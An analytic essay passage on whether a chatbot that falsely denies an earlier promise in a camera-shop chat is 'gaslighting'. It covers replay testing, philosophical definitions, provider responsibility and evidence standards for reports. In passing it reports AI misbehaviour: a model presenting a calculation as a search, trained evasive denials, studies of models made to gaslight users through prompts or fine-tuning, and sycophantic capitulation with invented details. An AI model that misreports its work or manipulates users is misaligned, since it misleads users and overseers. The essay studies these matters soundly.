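Guessing at an unknown system prompt can reverse the result. A replay through the API without the shop's instructions might produce no denials even if the full request would produce one every time. A retired model causes a similar problem because nobody outside the provider can run it. Testing its successor may show that the successor is reliable, but provides little evidence about the model that wrote the denial.

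The API can also behave differently from the app, even with the same model and messages. Williams and colleagues used replays to predict the rate of "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4, in which the model uses a web browser to do a calculation and presents it as a search. They estimated 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real one. If the two systems had matched perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

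OpenAI got this result even with access to its own software, so an outsider's replay could easily be further off. The camera shop can partly check for this by replaying some of the chatbot's ordinary answers from the same chat. If the new answers differ greatly from the originals, the replay system is probably a poor match. It may still be a poor match for denials even if the answers are similar, because most of OpenAI's predictions were reasonably accurate but the one for calculator hacking was not.

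Several causes acting together can mislead a tester who changes only one thing at a time. Suppose the shop tests both the missing promise and the new return policy, and gets these invented results:

| | Instructions give 30 days | Instructions give 14 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Promise present | 0 of 20 denials | 2 of 20 denials |
| Promise removed | 3 of 20 denials | 17 of 20 denials |

A tester who starts with the promise present and the old policy would see 2 denials after changing only the policy and 3 after removing only the promise. Both numbers are small, so the tester might conclude that neither change matters. Denials become common only when the promise is missing and the instructions contradict it, so the tester has to run all four combinations to find the cause. With five possible causes there would be 32 combinations, or 640 runs at 20 each. A shop could do that many runs for one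 serious dispute, but a customer retrying answers by hand could not.

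## Whether a denial without a motive can be gaslighting

The camera shop can use a replay test to find out why its chatbot wrote "I never said 30 days". Whether that counts as gaslighting also depends on what the word means, and philosophers disagree about whether a gaslighter has to be trying to do something to the victim.

### Where the word comes from

In Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, Jack secretly searches the apartment above his own for jewels. His wife, Bella, notices the gas lights dimming when he is out, and he tries to convince her that she can't trust her perceptions. In the 1944 film, the couple are Gregory and Paula, and Gregory's long-term plan is to make Paula think she is going mad.

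London Review of Books' *I suppose I must have* traces the term "gaslighting" in psychoanalytic writing to the late 1960s. It was Merriam-Webster's word of the year in 2022. The dictionary's main definition, which Philosophy News reproduces, is psychological manipulation, usually over a long period, that makes victims question their own thoughts, perceptions or memories. A second definition is grossly misleading someone, especially for one's own advantage.

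A customer who uses "gaslighting" in the second sense is making a much smaller accusation. Some journalists use the word even more loosely. Tom's Guide's *AI isn’t gaining consciousness — it’s just gaslighting you* is about chatbots that reinforce a user's unusual ideas, which is nearly the opposite of denying what the user says.

### The dispute over intention

Most of the philosophical debate starts from Kate Abramson's "Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting" (2014). She defines gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which someone tries, "consciously or not", to make another person feel that their reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are "utterly without grounds". McDonald explains in *Communicative Gaslighting* (2024) that the gaslighter on this account aims to destroy the victim's ability to disagree at all. Abramson's definition requires an aim, though it may be subconscious.

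McDonald objects that underlying desires are hard to observe, even for the person who has them. She asks instead whether the behaviour functions to undermine the victim's trust in their own judgment. Her account still requires intentional misrepresentation, so a person who isn't trying to mislead can't gaslight anyone.

In *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, Stark (2019) distinguishes epistemic from manipulative gaslighting. Epistemic gaslighting is unintentional and occurs when a listener disbelieves someone's report of a harm because of prejudice about that person's social identity. Manipulative gaslighting has an aim. The gaslighter sidesteps the evidence, then "displaces" the dispute by blaming the victim's judgment on a defect, such as a bad memory.

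Other philosophers drop the aim. Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky argues that a remark made in good faith can be gaslighting if it is likely to make hearers doubt their interpretation of events because they belong to a marginalised group and are already prone to self-doubt. Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, goes further and requires neither prejudice nor a marginalised victim. On his account, A gaslights B by communicating a claim *p* if four conditions hold:

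1. A intentionally communicates *p* to B.
2. B knows, and A is in a position to know, that if *p* is true, B has good reason to think they lack competence in some area, such as remembering or seeing.
3. A doesn't correctly and with knowledge-level justification believe *p*, or that B lacks that competence.
4. B gives A's word significant weight.

The victim, Bella, must then either believe Jack and conclude that something is badly wrong with her mind, or disbelieve him and probably lose her marriage.

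The second condition has to exclude ordinary disagreements, so Kirk-Giannini asks how strongly the claim challenges the victim's competence. If someone looks at a yellow vase in good light and you insist it is blue, you are gaslighting them, because a healthy person doesn't make that mistake even once. Telling a palaeontologist that her theory about dinosaurs is implausible isn't gaslighting, because competent palaeontologists are often wrong about such things.

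### Three versions of the camera example

The example could have three versions. In the first, the shop's software had cut the promise from the model's context. In the second, the promise was in the context, but the model denied it because training had made it evasive. In the third, the promise was again missing, but the provider knew that its product dropped old messages without notice and chose not to tell users.

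| Account | Promise truncated | Promise visible, model evasive | Provider knew and gave no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson | No, because nobody has the aim | Only if a trained habit can count as an aim to undermine the customer | Only if people at the company had that aim |
| Stark, manipulative kind | No | Evidence sidestepped, but an aim and an accusation against the customer are also needed | Not from silence alone |
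| McDonald | No | Only if a model can misrepresent something intentionally | Possible, if the silence was meant to mislead and undermines self-trust |
| Podosky | Possibly, for customers already prone to self-doubt | The same | The silence adds nothing to the denial itself |
| Kirk-Giannini | Only if a chatbot can communicate intentionally and the denial is a strong enough challenge | The same | The silence adds nothing to the denial itself |

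None of these accounts was written with chatbots in mind, so the verdicts here are applications of them. On Kirk-Giannini's account, the verdict is the same whether the promise was truncated or visible, but for Abramson and Stark, the reason for the denial matters a great deal.

To set aside whether a machine can intend anything, suppose a human employee takes over the chat at the fortieth message. Her printout starts at the eighth exchange, and she writes, "We never said 30 days."

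Stark considers a similar case, in which a man is late because of a bug in his calendar. When he denies being late, he isn't gaslighting his friend, because he has evidence for his claim. By the same reasoning, the employee isn't gaslighting either, though this is less clear if she knows that the printouts often start late and doesn't mention it.

Under Kirk-Giannini's account, the employee might still be gaslighting even if she is honest, because her claim is false. The second condition is the difficult one. Misremembering one number from a long chat is a normal mistake, so a bare denial only weakly challenges the customer's memory. The challenge is much stronger if the customer read the number ten seconds ago, or if the reply adds, "You must be imagining things."

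Whether the customer can see the transcript also matters. A customer who can scroll up and find "You have 30 days" has little reason to give the denial much weight, so the fourth condition may fail. Someone who heard the promise in a voice chat can't check it this way. In George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, which McDonald uses as an example, the pigs secretly repaint the commandments on the barn wall and then insist they always read that way. Truncation, by contrast, changes only the copy of the conversation that the model receives, not the transcript the customer sees.

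Some chatbot replies resemble gaslighting about the meaning of words. In *Animal Farm*, when the animals object that the pigs are sleeping in beds, a pig replies that a bed is merely a place to sleep. ChatGPT similarly claimed that tequila's "sugar content" didn't mean sugar, though nothing in that chat shows an intention to mislead.

### Whether "gaslighting" misdescribes a fault

One position is that the word "gaslighting" doesn't apply to chatbots. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that chatbots mimic human language but lack the moral and rational capacities that real respect between people requires. If a chatbot can't respect a customer, it is hard to see how it could set out to undermine one.

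Psychologist Robin Stern lists a need to control, manipulation and a power dynamic among the components of gaslighting. She discusses a two-hour conversation in which Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, unsettled a journalist, and writes that it contained examples of gaslighting behaviour but wasn't an abusive gaslighting relationship. A single denial, such as "I never said 30 days", is further from such a relationship than that conversation was.

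Calling the denial gaslighting also creates a practical problem, because it leads people to look for a motive when they should be checking the request log. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus makes a similar complaint about "hallucination", saying the word wrongly implies that chatbots misperceive the world.

But "fault" can also be misleading. If someone decided to save money on tokens and the software dropped the promise as a result, the software worked as designed. "Fault" is also a poor description of trained evasiveness, because repairing the shop's software would not remove it. And a customer who complains of gaslighting may be describing what the exchange was like, without assuming anything about the chatbot's mind.

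### Whether the effect on the user is enough

Another position is that the damage to the customer's confidence is what matters. Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, points out that if gaslighting must be manipulative, nobody can establish that it happened without proving something about another person's intentions. Victims can rarely do that, and the camera customer can't do it for a language model. Rietdijk (2021), in *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting*, similarly focuses on the effects on victims in politics and argues that this reveals harms that would otherwise be missed.

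The argument is more persuasive for people who rely heavily on a chatbot. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024) includes emotional attachment in its catalogue of psychological risks that users report. An attached user faces a dilemma a little more like Bella's, whereas the camera customer can decide that the shop's chatbot is unreliable and lose almost nothing.

The same catalogue lists "erosion of trust" in the chatbot as an effect. That is a different harm, and here it may be a healthy response, because a customer who scrolls up and stops believing the chatbot still trusts their own memory. The catalogue's item on gaslighting describes the chatbot as having "tried" to do it, so even a list built around users' experiences includes intention.

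A denial's effect alone can't make it gaslighting, because true denials can have the same effect. If the customer really had misread "13 days" as "30 days", a correct denial would also shake their confidence. One reader of Kirk-Giannini's summary asked whether nature gaslights us, and an optical illusion might qualify if gaslighting were defined only by its effect. Kirk-Giannini's account excludes such cases because nature doesn't communicate intentionally. But requiring intentional communication again raises the question of whether a chatbot communicates intentionally.

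*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024) lists, among harms that build up over a relationship, repeated mistakes and interactions that show an agent's past statements weren't truthful. A report can document both in the camera customer's chats without deciding whether the denials were gaslighting.

### Whether the provider is responsible

The third position is that the company should be suspected of gaslighting, rather than the chatbot, because the company decided that messages would disappear from the context while they stayed on the screen, and it decided whether to show a notice. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, even though they can't control every output, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use the product.

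*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a difficulty for this. A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm that people could hardly have predicted or controlled, so nobody can fairly be held accountable. The paper argues that chatbots produce such gaps in a particularly convincing way. Evasiveness that training produced unintentionally might create such a gap. Silent truncation fits much less well, because the company can foresee that it will lead to false denials, even if it can't predict their wording. The company could even use its logs to estimate how many to expect each month.

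Still, being responsible for a harm is different from gaslighting someone. In a 2024 book quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Abramson writes that "people gaslight, social structures don't". Companies are made up of people, but those people may have left out the notice because they wanted a tidy screen or never thought about it. Even when Anthropic hid a safeguard in Fable 5, its stated reason was to stop people from probing the safeguard, not to make them doubt themselves.

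"The provider" can also be the wrong company. If the camera shop wrote the code that drops old messages, the firm that trained the model may not know about it. A notice on a help page is also a disclosure of some kind, although few customers will have read it before arguing about a camera.

The case for calling the denial gaslighting is much stronger if a person joins in it. Suppose the customer complains, and an employee who knows about the truncation replies, without checking the log, "Our system doesn't make mistakes like that. You must have misremembered." The employee has sidestepped the evidence and blamed the customer's memory, which are Stark's two tactics. If the employee meant to get the customer to drop the complaint by making them doubt their own memory, all of the accounts that require intention could apply.

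The shop could do the same thing through the chatbot by instructing it to persuade customers that they misremember. *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks of roughly this kind, in which the attacker has the motive and uses prompts or further training to make a model gaslight its users, so the model needs no motive of its own.

### When the user is the gaslighter

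Some of the machine-learning studies of user pressure use the word in the other direction. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, "negation-based gaslighting" means that a user rejects a model's correct answer and presses it to accept a false one. The study measures how often this succeeds with the sycophancy rate,

$$\text{SR}=\frac{\text{correct answers that become wrong after pressure}}{\text{answers that were correct at first}}.$$

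On 1,013 questions about videos, pressure cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 69% to 31%, a sycophancy rate of about 55%. The models often invented events or details in the video to justify their new answers. Extra instructions to rely on the video lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate to about 9%, but Qwen3-VL's only from 72% to 64%.

*Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term in the same way. In its example, a model correctly counts four people wearing hats, the user contradicts it, and the model changes its answer to five and makes up a reason. The user is gaslighting the model here, so the 55% is not evidence that chatbots gaslight people.

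### What a report can say

A report on the camera case should claim only as much as its records support. The table starts with the least evidence.

| What the writer has | What the report can say | What it can't say yet |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's account | "A customer reports that the chatbot denied promising 30 days." | That the promise appeared |
| A continuous recording or an export showing both messages on one branch | "The chatbot denied a statement that appears earlier in the same conversation." | That the model could see the statement |
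| A request log without the promise | "The software hadn't sent the promise to the model." | Who knew this could happen |
| A complete request log with the promise | "The model denied a statement that was in its context." | That it lied, or usually does this |
| Replays of that request | "The model denied the promise in 15 of 20 runs." | Why |
| Replays without the shop's instruction, in which the denials stop | "The shop's instruction caused most of the denials." | That the shop wanted a false denial, unless the instruction asks for one |
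| Replays on many matched topics, with instructions and other causes ruled out | "The model appears to have a learned tendency to deny such statements." | That anyone trained it for that purpose |
| Training records that show developers rewarding such denials | "Developers trained the model to deny such statements." | That they meant to make users doubt their memory |

"The model was trained to deny it" is especially easy to misuse, because it can mean either that training produced the habit or that somebody wanted it. Raters who don't reread the earlier messages could produce the habit without anyone wanting it. "The model learned to deny it" is better unless the records show that someone intended it.

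Claims about a provider need their own evidence. An investigator would have to check the app and help pages as they were on the date of the chat to show that the provider didn't tell users it dropped old messages. Showing that the provider knew this caused false denials would take something like a dated bug report or an internal message.

If the customer used the word "gaslighting", the report can quote it and attribute it to them. A writer who uses the word in their own voice should say which meaning they intend and whom they are accusing. For example, readers can check the claim "By Kirk-Giannini's definition, the employee gaslighted the customer" against that definition's four conditions. If the writer says only "The chatbot gaslighted the customer", readers can't tell whether the writer found a motive or just a missing message.
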